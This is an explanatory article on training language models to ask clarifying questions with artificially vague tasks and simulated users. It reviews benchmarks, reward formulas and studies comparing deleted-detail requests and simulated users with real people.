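# Do Language Models Trained on Artificially Vague Tasks Ask Useful Questions of Real Users?

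## Training on artificial vagueness and the question of transfer

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user, before or during a task, to get information missing from the request. Someone who types "plan us a weekend in Lisbon" has a budget and a travelling companion in mind but mentions neither. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the model needs to do what the user wants. The model can guess or ask, and it usually guesses. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 queries that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. More than half lacked critical information, and the models they tested asked about it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

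The way developers tune assistants may be part of the cause. Annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) make the plausible conjecture that annotators prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question, because the question's benefit only comes one turn later.

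Several groups have since trained models to ask questions, mostly on tasks that the researchers deliberately made vague. The models improve on those tasks, but it is much less clear whether they then ask real users useful questions. This doubt comes from what researchers had to do to get a training signal.

### A booking with two details deleted

Training needs a score, but natural requests, which people write for their own purposes outside any experiment, don't come with one. Suppose a log contains the message "Can you book a table at Rosa's for 7.30 pm?" and a model responds by asking how many people are coming. Whether that question was worth asking depends on what the writer had in mind, but the log contains only what they typed.

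Deleting a detail avoids this problem, because whoever deletes it knows what is missing. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask about descriptions of images. They explain that the training environment stores the missing information where the model can't see it, so the share that the model recovers can serve directly as the reward, the number that training tries to raise.

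In an invented example, the complete request is "Book a table for four at Rosa's on Friday 12 June at 7.30 pm." A second language model splits it into restaurant, party size, date and time, removes the party size and the date, and rewrites the rest as something a person might send: "Can you book a table at Rosa's for 7.30 pm?" The model in training receives only that sentence, and the two removed details become the answer key.

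The model asks which day the booking is for. The question goes to a simulated user, a language model prompted or trained to play the user. Its instructions contain the complete request, so it replies that the day is Friday 12 June. The model then asks about allergies, which the complete request doesn't mention, so the simulated user can't answer. The model stops asking and books a table for two on Friday 12 June at 7.30 pm. The date is right but the party size is wrong, so the model's reward is 1/2.

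M R and colleagues give the general formula. With H the set of hidden details, w the importance of each, and c equal to 1 if the final result contains the detail and 0 if it doesn't:

$$u = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, c_i}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

With equal weights, the booking scores 1/2. If party size has weight 0.9 and date 0.6, it scores 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. A lucky guess counts as much as the user's answer, so the booking would have received full marks if the model had written "four" without asking.

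Much depends on how the simulated user responds when the model asks for information the user wasn't given. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) requires the user to reply "That is irrelevant" to any question that can't be answered from its background notes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) requires the user to say that it doesn't remember.

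Deleting a detail can also turn a request into a different one that is still clear. If the complete request asked for a table on the terrace, removing "on the terrace" would leave a complete request for an ordinary table, and the model would have no reason to ask a question. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, guard against this by running agents on every shortened task. If all the runs fail the original test in the same way, a judge model checks whether the agents simply followed the new wording. Of 233 shortened tasks made from a set of simulated office tasks, they classed 18 as new tasks and discarded them.

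### A booking with a scripted goal

The alternative starts with a simulated user and doesn't require a complete request. Someone gives the simulated user a private goal, such as taking their parents out for their anniversary on Friday 12 June, with four people, a limit of £160 and a father who can't manage stairs. The simulated user opens with "Can you book us a table somewhere nice?", and the model again receives only that line.

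Suppose the model asks about the day, the number of people and the budget, gets a straight answer each time, and books an upstairs dining room at £35 a head. A judge model compares the booking with the script and scores it 0.75 because it meets three of the four requirements. If the designers also subtract 0.05 per question, the reward is 0.60. Because the reward depends on the outcome, a question raises the reward only if the model uses the answer.

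Real implementations score conversations differently. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives the simulated user a hidden persona, and GPT-4, which can see that persona, writes an ideal response to the task. A conversation scores higher the more it raises the probability of the ideal response under the model as it was before this training. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) samples possible continuations of the conversation after each reply and scores the whole conversation on task success and a judge's rating of engagement, minus a penalty for length.

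Deletion and scripting are often combined. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to blur a precise software or research task and gives the precise version to the simulated user as a private goal. The simulated user in *ToolTurns* (2026) likewise releases omitted locations, dates and names bit by bit as the agent asks. Pure deletion can still only hide what somebody once wrote into a request, whereas a script can include details that hardly anyone would mention in a first message, such as the father's knees.

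### How the scores change the model

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model's behaviour. The policy is the model in its current state, whose weights determine when it asks, what it asks and when it acts. The policy has several separate conversations with the simulated user about the same vague request, and each conversation receives a reward. If four attempts at the Rosa's booking score 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the average is 1/2. The algorithm then makes the model's words in the conversation that scored 1 slightly more probable and its words in the one that scored 0 slightly less probable, and makes no adjustment for the two that scored 1/2. As this is repeated with other requests, questions that tend to come before good bookings become more common, without anyone writing a rule about dates and party sizes.

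Methods vary in how they assign credit. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has eight training environments, including travel booking with hidden preferences. It can reward each turn separately, but the researchers found that how they scored the whole conversation mattered more. Andukuri and colleagues use a simpler method, generating ten conversations per task and persona, keeping the best, and fine-tuning on it.

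This training requires many conversations. Each update in the training of M R and colleagues takes 256 dialogues (eight requests, 32 attempts each), and a run can last 300 updates, or nearly 77,000 dialogues. Wu and colleagues call sampling that many continuations with human participants costly and impractical, so researchers use simulated users instead.

### From training to use

Transfer is a gain learned on artificial tasks that persists with natural requests, human users or both. To see what might go wrong, let J(requests, users) be a policy's average success with a given kind of request and a given kind of user. Requests can be artificial (A) or natural (N), and users simulated (S) or human (H). Training raises J(A, S). Use depends on J(N, H). The change from one to the other is a sum of two terms:

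$$J(N,H) - J(A,S) = \big[J(N,S) - J(A,S)\big] + \big[J(N,H) - J(N,S)\big]$$

The left bracket is the effect of swapping artificial for natural requests, the right bracket the effect of swapping simulated for human users. Here are some invented success rates for a trained policy:

| | Simulated users | Human users |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial requests | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Natural requests | 0.65 | 0.50 |

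The total change is −0.30. If the requests are swapped first, the requests and the users each account for −0.15. If the users are swapped first, they account for 0.74 − 0.80 = −0.06 and the requests for 0.50 − 0.74 = −0.24. The split depends on the order because the two swaps interact. People can supply the date about as well as a simulation can when they have a tidy booking in front of them, but not when their own plans are half made. Saying that "half the loss comes from the users" therefore means little without saying which swap came first.

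Neither term has to be negative. Qian and colleagues report that their models could do better with real users than with simulated ones, which they attribute to the cooperative guidance that people offer. M R and colleagues object that this study had only five participants and a protocol vulnerable to data leakage, so it is weak evidence, but the effect it reports is still possible.

There is reason to expect the users term to grow as conversations get longer. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, point out that the user is part of the environment in which the policy learns, because each reply determines the situation the policy faces next. A role-playing language model replies predictably, so training covers a narrow range of conversations. One odd reply from a person can take the policy outside that range,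 and it then has to ask its next question in a situation unlike those it trained on.

J measures a model's level of success, but transfer concerns the gain from training, so the untrained model needs its own table. Suppose the untrained model scores 0.40 with artificial requests and simulated users, and 0.48 with natural requests and human users. Training could then have raised success by 0.40 in the first setting and only 0.02 in the second, even though the trained model succeeds half the time with human users. Suh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an assistant for general helpfulness over several turns. Its average score with the role-playing simulator used in training rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but human participants preferred it to the untrained assistant in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. The two results come from different tasks and different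 measures (a judge model's score and a person's choice between two replies), so they can't be entered in the same table, but they show that a large gain in simulation can coexist with no detectable gain among people.

The sum also obscures two differences. One is the share of requests that need a question, which the sum includes in its requests term. In the training data of Sun and colleagues, twelve of every thirteen copies of a task are vague. Annotators judged about 56% of the Google search queries that Zhang, Knox and Choi use to be ambiguous. A policy that always asks would ask an unnecessary question for about 44 of every 100 of those queries, even if it handled each ambiguous query as well as it had in training.

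The other is whether the score measures what users value, which the sum cannot show because all four cells use the same score. A simulated user who is asked how many people are coming reads the number off its instructions, while a person may have to message three friends first. Sun and colleagues try to account for this effort by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for a question whose answer would require work beyond the original task description. Such questions stayed negligible during training. With human participants, however, the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the models it was compared with, as well as more easy ones. Sun and colleagues partly attribute the extra burden to a mismatch between simulated and real estimates of effort.

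### Three grades of evidence

Few experiments change one thing at a time, so it matters how closely each one resembles real use. The one that resembles it least combines real requests with simulated answers. Zhang, Knox and Choi start with queries that people typed into Google, for which annotators had supplied one or more acceptable answers. GPT-4 then plays one user per answer and responds to the model's question accordingly. This provides evidence only about transfer to real requests. Its weakness is that nobody knows which answer the original searcher wanted, so the intention is the annotators' reconstruction.

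Studies in which people pursue an assigned goal are closer to real use. M R and colleagues showed participants a target picture and had them write their own request for it and answer questions for as long as they liked. Sun and colleagues assigned programmers a software bug and kept the full description visible. The answers come from people, who can get impatient, but participants can look up the goal they were given, much as the simulated user does. By the definition above, the requests aren't natural either, since people wrote them for an experiment. Suh and colleagues went slightly further by letting participants choose a writing goal from a list, so that they could pick a subject they knew.

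In the last grade, people pursue their own goals, which is what "use" means. They may not have the answer yet. Zhang, Bao and colleagues note that a shopper's preferences can form or change during the conversation, which a fixed set of hidden details cannot represent. The original difficulty also returns because there is no answer key. The researcher has to rely on what people do and report, such as whether they accepted the result, how long it took, and whether they found the questions worth answering.

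## How requests with deleted details differ from requests people write

To make a deleted-detail task, a researcher or a program chooses which details to remove from a complete request. People writing their own requests may leave out a detail because they don't know it or think it too obvious to mention. A model trained on one kind of omission may ask poor questions about the other. Two studies from 2026 compare the two kinds, one for requests to coding agents and one for questions to research agents.

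### How researchers choose what to delete

LHAW, the set by Pu and colleagues, uses the most systematic procedure. They looked at where agents failed on 33 tasks in a simulated software company and settled on four kinds of missing information. The goal is what the agent should produce. Constraints are the limits and rules it must respect, such as a budget. The input is the file or data source it should use, and the context is background knowledge, such as who "the team" are. A language model splits each complete request into pieces, assigns each piece to one of the four kinds, and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 for how likely its removal is to make the task fail (criticality) and for how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). These scores give a ranking:

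$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A budget gets priority 1 if the task requires it and nothing else hints at it. A file format that is equally necessary but half guessable gets 0.5.

The program then deletes one or two pieces. Pu and colleagues run agents on the shortened tasks to remove new tasks and sort the rest into three classes. If every attempt fails, the omission is "outcome-critical". If some succeed and the results vary, the task is "divergent", and if all the attempts end in the same success, it is "benign". Pu and colleagues released 285 shortened tasks covering office work, coding and the use of software tools: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They chose this mix. For the tool-use tasks, they generated 666 candidates and sampled 100 to reach the proportions they wanted. The share of outcome-critical tasks therefore doesn't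 show how often an omission in a natural request would make the task fail.

Agents recovered much of the performance they lost from the deletions when they could ask a simulated user questions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 tool-use tasks in their complete form. With details deleted, it solved 47 without asking questions and 78 when it could ask, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. However, the simulated user was given the deleted details and told to answer questions about them, and otherwise to let the agent use its own judgement.

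The program can also replace a piece with a vague phrase such as "the file", although the released tasks use only deletion. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases could be particularly hard for agents, which often assumed, confidently and wrongly, that they knew which file was meant. An agent is more likely to notice that something is missing when the phrase is deleted. People do write "the file", so gaps in the released tasks may be easier to spot than gaps in natural requests.

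In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed far more from each request. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) on the code-hosting site GitHub and has tests that check the solution. Human reviewers had already judged these issues to be sufficiently specified. GPT-4o summarised each issue, with instructions to keep specific terminology but cut the detail, while a simulated user had the full text.

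Vijayvargiya and colleagues then compared the summaries with issues people had written for real projects, which annotators had marked as underspecified. The real issues contained more code, error messages and line references, more information about reproducing the problem, more links, and more half-finished sentences. No feature was more common in the summaries. A person can evidently paste in an entire error message and still leave out something essential, whereas GPT-4o's summaries lack detail throughout. The researchers didn't run agents on the real underspecified issues, because nobody had a complete version to compare them with.

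A model trained on thin summaries may learn the wrong cue for asking questions. In one experiment in *Ambig-SWE*, agents received either a full issue or its summary and could ask questions if they wished. Most models were bad at asking only when they had the summary, although the two look so different that telling them apart should be easy. Claude Sonnet 4 got 89% right when its instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked and so scored 50%. A model could do very well on this test by learning to ask whenever a request is short on detail. With real developers, that rule would lead it to ask about almost every request, because they rarely include much detail.

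### What developers leave out

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence on developers. It collects logs from people who installed a tool that records their sessions with coding agents and publishes them alongside the code. By September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts. These developers work in public and opted in to a new tool, so they are early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

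*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) started with an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions and kept the 1,589 first prompts that asked for new code or a bug fix. It then removed 542 prompts that a language model had generated, nearly all of them plans drafted by the coding agent Claude Code, and another 273 that contained text inserted by a tool. A few further exclusions left 718 prompts written by people, which the paper compared with 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

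GPT-5.4 labelled the developers' prompts and the benchmark issues by the fields in GitHub's issue templates. For a bug, the fields are the problem, the steps to reproduce it, the desired behaviour, the software environment, and additional information, such as links or dates. For a new feature, they are the feature itself, the motivation, and additional information. In total, 88% of the developers' prompts contained only a statement of the problem or feature, sometimes with additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. The statement appeared alone in 64% of the prompts and 2.5% of the issues.

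GPT-5.4 also classed 87% of the prompts as casual and 94% of the issues as formal. About half the prompts contained a command, while 89% of the issues mainly described a state of affairs. The prompts averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the task descriptions in conventional benchmarks. A few developers pasting in long error logs could have raised the prompts' average, so the typical prompt may be shorter.

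An agent doesn't always need the information in a missing field. One of the shortened tasks in RealSWE reads, in full, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." It gives no motivation, but a competent developer could probably implement it. The 88% therefore measures how far natural requests depart from the template, not the share that need a question.

### Which omissions cost the most

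To test whether the sparseness matters, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the developers' prompts, leaving the code and tests unchanged. The new prompts described the problem or feature in a casual tone, and only about a quarter included any other information. Seven models solved an average of 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks with these prompts. The drops ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 (34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9% to 45.9%). The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

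For four of the models, the researchers also removed the fields one after another. The last column of this table shows the average change across those models.

| Field | In developers' prompts | In benchmark issues | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8.0 |
| Bug: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | −0.8 |
| Bug: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | +0.7 |
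| Bug: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% | −1.8 |
| Feature: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | −3.4 |

The desired behaviour contributes several times as much to an agent's success as the other three bug fields together, but developers almost never state it. Leaving out the steps to reproduce a bug or the environment had no measurable effect, probably because an agent working inside the code can run the program and look up the installed versions itself. The evidence for motivation is weaker. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points without it, but the other three models' losses (1.8 to 2.8 points) weren't statistically significant. When Kim and colleagues rewrote complete issues in a casual tone without removing any details, no model's success changed significantly.

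A program that creates training tasks by deleting fields at random would often remove the steps to reproduce a bug, so the model would practise asking for something it can do without. Deleting mainly the desired behaviour would at least give the model practice in asking the most useful question.

The agents in these experiments couldn't ask questions, though, so the results show which omissions hurt but not whether asking about them would help. Kim and colleagues suggest that users may leave out the desired behaviour because they don't realise its value or aren't clear about it themselves. In the second case, asking for it may not produce a usable answer.

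The rewritten tasks were also still made by deleting details. The 718 prompts supplied the proportions and tone, but the tasks and the missing text came from GitHub issues. Each SWE-bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements stating the behaviour its tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged that list into the task description before dividing it into fields. Where a requirement ended up under desired behaviour, deleting it also removed a description of what the tests check. An agent could then write a fix that a real user would accept and still fail the tests. Some of the 8.0 points may come from this. The strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5, weren't tested.

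### What researchers added on a second try

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web and academic literature in many steps and write a long report with citations. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science asked one of these agents questions from their own work. If an answer fell short, they revised the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied. They then shared the history of every question that hadn't worked the first time.

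This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 of them, the final query added information. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope (a period, place, population or field), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. About a fifth lacked more than one of these. In the other 27 pairs, the researcher added nothing, so a different wording was apparently enough. Questions that worked immediately aren't in the data, so the percentages describe failed first attempts and are weak evidence about research queries in general.

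Wen and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 mini to make the same three kinds of omission in queries from three existing benchmarks. They call the resulting framework UNDERSPEC-DR. Three agents answered the complete and shortened queries, and a judge model scored every answer against the criteria for the complete query. In one example, the complete query was about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and the answer scored 0.83. When the query didn't mention the surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and the score fell to 0.42.

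On the ResearchQA benchmark, an agent called DR Tulu scored an average of 0.79 with the full requests, 0.62 with requests that lacked scope, 0.57 with generic terms in place of technical ones, and 0.29 when GPT-5.4 mini removed everything it could. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less, often by too little to be statistically significant. Across all three agents and benchmarks, the most severe shortening lowered scores by 26% to 65%. The agents were answering a somewhat different question but still citing sources properly, as the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them didn't fall significantly.

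Part of the fall in quality comes from the scoring, because an agent that answers the shortened query sensibly still loses marks for not covering the original one. The shortened version can also score higher by luck. In another query, GPT-5.4 mini changed "sodium hydroxide" to "a base" and "zeolite" to "a mineral adsorbent", and DR Tulu's score rose from 0.59 to 0.84 because the agent discussed the original materials anyway.

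The agents' instructions didn't mention that a query might be incomplete. Wen and colleagues used a model to sort each response into one of three categories: the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the three benchmarks for the most severely shortened queries.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
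|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2 to 1.0% | 12.6 to 51.0% | 48.0 to 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6 to 18.1% | 7.6 to 32.6% | 54.7 to 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5 to 2.0% | 6.0 to 18.0% | 80.0 to 92.8% |

All three agents stated assumptions most often on DeepResearch Bench.

When only one kind of information was missing, no agent asked the user a question in more than 9.5% of cases on any benchmark. In three of the four kinds of shortening, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers where the agent noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed only the worse gaps, which were also harder to fill by guessing.

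### What the near-chance test establishes

Before shortening the benchmark queries, Wen and colleagues checked whether their method produced queries like the ones people write. They applied it to the researchers' final queries, which gave 486 shortened versions, and paired each one with the first query the researcher had typed. They then asked GPT-4o to pick the machine-made query in each pair. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in a second run with the order reshuffled, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

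The 58% is a little further from chance than it looks, because it means about 282 correct picks out of 486, while guessing would average 243 with a standard deviation of 11. But the pairs aren't independent, since the 486 versions come from only 176 queries. The 54% could well be luck. Most likely, GPT-4o sometimes detects a slight difference in wording.

This result suggests that the shortened queries don't have an obvious machine-made style, unlike GPT-4o's summaries of GitHub issues, which differ visibly from what people write. But the only judge was GPT-4o, which was given no examples, and a classifier trained on pairs of human and shortened queries might find differences it missed. All the human queries came from three people, whose first attempts may not resemble anyone else's. The test also used shortened versions of those people's queries, while the experiments on answer quality used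 benchmark queries.

Even a result of exactly 50% would concern only the wording, not what the users know. Suppose a shortened query and a human one both read, "How does temperature affect the nets of a fungus that traps worms?" The shortened query comes from a complete one that names the species, *Duddingtonia flagrans*, and a simulated user will give that name when the model asks. The person who typed the same sentence may have heard about the fungus in a talk and never caught the name, in which case the model's question is useless.

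### Short questions to a chatbot

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, looked at more ordinary users than developers and researchers. They took 500 questions from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4o classed more than 75% of them as underspecified.

The 75% figure fits with the other evidence that people leave a lot out, but a developer can't use it to decide how often an assistant should ask questions. Kirsten and colleagues wanted to know how many questions have several valid answers, and they told GPT-4o to call a question underspecified if it lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. Their example is "Why do people lie?", which can be answered through psychology, sociology or philosophy. Someone who types that would presumably be happy with a short answer that touches on all three. Kirsten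 and colleagues describe no human check of the labels. They kept only English questions of 15 to 100 characters that ended in a question mark, which leaves little room for detail and excludes anyone who pasted in a document or typed an instruction.

### Omissions that deletion can't imitate

Because deletion can only hide what somebody once wrote down, it misses several reasons why natural requests lack details.

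Real users sometimes don't know the answer to an agent's question, which rarely happens with simulated users. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user had more information than the person who wrote the issue, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues also told it which files needed changing. Agents obtained this information in 9% to 31% of issues, depending on the model, and five of the six models did better on those issues than on the rest. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for instance, solved 60% of them and 38% of the others. But a person who reports a crash often doesn't know which file caused it. Training with this set-up would therefore reward agents for asking a question that many real users couldn't answer.

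The logs in SWE-chat include what Baumann and colleagues call vague requesters, who give broad instructions and leave the implementation decisions to the agent. They reproduce one session in which the user delegates every decision. The log doesn't show whether the user didn't know what to specify or didn't care. Either way, asking for a missing detail, as a model learns to do on deleted-detail tasks, would produce little useful information.

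A user can also use the wrong term. When GPT-5.4 mini replaces "*Duddingtonia flagrans*" with "a fungus", the result is vague but true. Someone who misremembers the name and types another species writes a request with no visible gap, so the model has no reason to ask. Wen and colleagues found missing terminology in 37% of their 176 pairs, but they illustrate it with edited benchmark queries, so it isn't clear how often a first query contained a wrong term and how often just a vague one. It also isn't clear that the researchers could have supplied the right term when they started, because they revised their queries after reading a report and may well have learned the term from it.

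Preferences can form in the same way. In one logged SWE-chat session, a developer first wants to hide a command from a program's users, then decides partway through to remove it. If the model had first asked, "Do you want to hide it or remove it?", the developer might well have given a clear answer, to hide it, that soon turned out to be wrong. Baumann and colleagues' labelling model found a change of goal in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. Smaller adjustments are far more common. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of their prompts, whereas the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Sometimes users who pushed back only reported that the code didn't work, but sometimes they added information that the first request lacked.

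Finally, people leave things out because the context supplies them. In another logged session, the agent overlooked a field that the software interface already provided, and the developer had to point it out. The request didn't need to mention the field, because the agent could have found it by reading the interface. For the same reason, some prompts look empty to labellers who see them without the surrounding conversation. Baumann and colleagues show one that their labelling model labelled "other" because it lacked context.

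People deliberately omit details that an agent can recover, so a gap in a natural request is often a reason to look around before asking. Artificial deletion removes such details only by chance, as in LHAW's benign tasks. On LHAW's tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 92% of the time when context was missing and 37% of the time when a constraint was missing, although very few tasks lacked context. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4 explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about details that were in the code. A simulated user who has the deleted detail ready gives a model little reason to learn to look first, unless the reward penalizes questions.

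## How simulated users answer differently from people

The simulated users that answer a model's questions in training reply promptly and in full sentences. To find out how people differ, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) had 451 people play the role that a simulated user normally plays.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

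The tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents at an airline and an online shop. Each customer gets an instruction, for example to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent doesn't see the instruction, so it has to find out what the customer wants. It also has to follow the company's rules and change the right records in a database. At the end, a program checks the database.

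Zhou and colleagues used the same 165 tasks and the same agent (GPT-5.2) throughout, and varied only the customer. Thirty-one language models played the customer, as did three groups of human participants, each of which covered all the tasks. Afterwards, the customers answered survey questions about the agent, including whether it had asked too many clarifying questions and how much effort the answers took.

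The researchers summarise the results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which averages six parts. Four of them compare behaviour:

- Communication style covers things like politeness and the length of messages.
- Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers expressions of certainty and doubt, and the questions that customers put to the agent.
- Error reaction covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach.

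Each of these averages several simple counts. If M is the simulator's value for a count and H is the value for people, the score is:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns and people in 7.3% of theirs, for a score of 67 out of 100 (2 × 7.3 / 21.9). A simulator would also score 67 if it expressed uncertainty half as often as people.

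The fifth part compares outcomes. It sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty, takes the difference at each level between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, and averages the differences into a calibration error (ECE). The sixth compares the survey ratings. The index is then:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

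The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups with one another. The table also shows GPT-4o, which is often used as a simulated user, and UserLM-8b, a small model trained to play users.

| Part | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
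| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

About two-thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from communication style and survey ratings. Some of the style counts, such as how often a message contains a dash, have little to do with whether a clarifying question works. The gaps in information pattern and clarification are smaller, at 11 and 14 points. None of the six parts directly measures whether a customer gives a usable answer to the agent's question, so that evidence has to come from the individual counts and the transcripts.

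Newer models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The 31 models tested didn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026.

### What people leave for the agent to find out

In the study, 29.0% of people's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of turns by GPT-4o as a simulated user. In one task, a participant wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later, when the agent needed to know which order it was, "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, said it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the method of refund in one message. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

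The agent's lookup failed for the participant but worked for GPT-4o, although both customers gave the same name and postcode. Zhou and colleagues present this as a case of people revealing information gradually, but that is only part of the explanation.

The counts support the general pattern, though its size varies between simulators. UserLM-8b included 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two turns, while people put 32% of theirs there.

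GPT-4o often expressed uncertainty, but this doesn't make it more realistic at simulating users who give incomplete answers. In a task about exchanging a luggage set, it said it was crossing its fingers while supplying one email address after another, so it sounded nervous even though it had the information. An agent that took such remarks to mean the customer didn't know something would ask about the wrong things. UserLM-8b had the opposite fault. It expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of turns and strong certainty in 10.6%, while people expressed strong certainty in 1.0%.

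Human and simulated customers also responded differently to the agent's mistakes, which a confirmation question can catch only if the user is willing to say no. In an airline task, the agent pulled up a booking for the wrong trip and asked for confirmation. The human participant answered "No" and then, twice, "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, said it didn't know which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking the agent had found.

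GPT-4o changed its approach or asked for an alternative in 19.1% of turns, while people did so in 8.4%. This count is rough because it relies on phrases such as "instead" and covers all turns, not just those that follow an error.

### Why a forthcoming user makes questions look unnecessary

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulations as an "easy mode" because the simulated customers volunteer the information the agent needs and cooperate when it makes mistakes.

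Simulated users can make a question look less useful than it is if they volunteer more information than people do. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent handles 100 restaurant bookings, each of which needs a party size, and that any guess it makes is wrong. Simulated customers mention the number unprompted in 90 of the bookings and people do so in 40, so an agent that never asks completes 90 bookings in simulation and 40 with people. An agent that asks whenever the number is missing completes all 100 in simulation. If people give a usable answer 70% of the time, it completes 40 + 42 = 82 with them. Asking therefore adds 10 completed bookings in simulation and 42 with people.

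Asking adds 10 bookings in simulation and 42 with people, so a developer who looked only at the simulation would conclude that questions hardly matter. All ten questions in the simulation work, but 18 of the 60 put to people don't, so the developer would also overestimate how reliably questions work. These errors have opposite effects, since the first would lead the developer to have the agent ask too little, and the second to assume it can count on the answer when it does ask. Deleted-detail tasks reduce the first error, because the first message is fixed and lacks the detail, but they don't reduce the second.

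The verdicts of the program that checks the database often differed from the participants' own. Participants said that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is therefore a difference in how often the database entries were correct, rather than in how often participants were satisfied.

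Simulated users' ratings are also a poor substitute for the participants' ratings. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. A reward that includes a simulated user's rating of the conversation could well be too high for the same reason.

### Which people

The participants were also playing a part. Like the simulators, they were given an instruction, and they had no order of their own at stake. They all lived in the United States, and 89% had English as their main language. Zhou and colleagues removed conversations in which a judge model decided that the participant hadn't played the role or answered the survey carefully enough. When they checked the judge on a sample of 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including six that an author had considered acceptable. Real customers can be careless, so this filter may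 have made the human group look more like the simulators than actual customers would.

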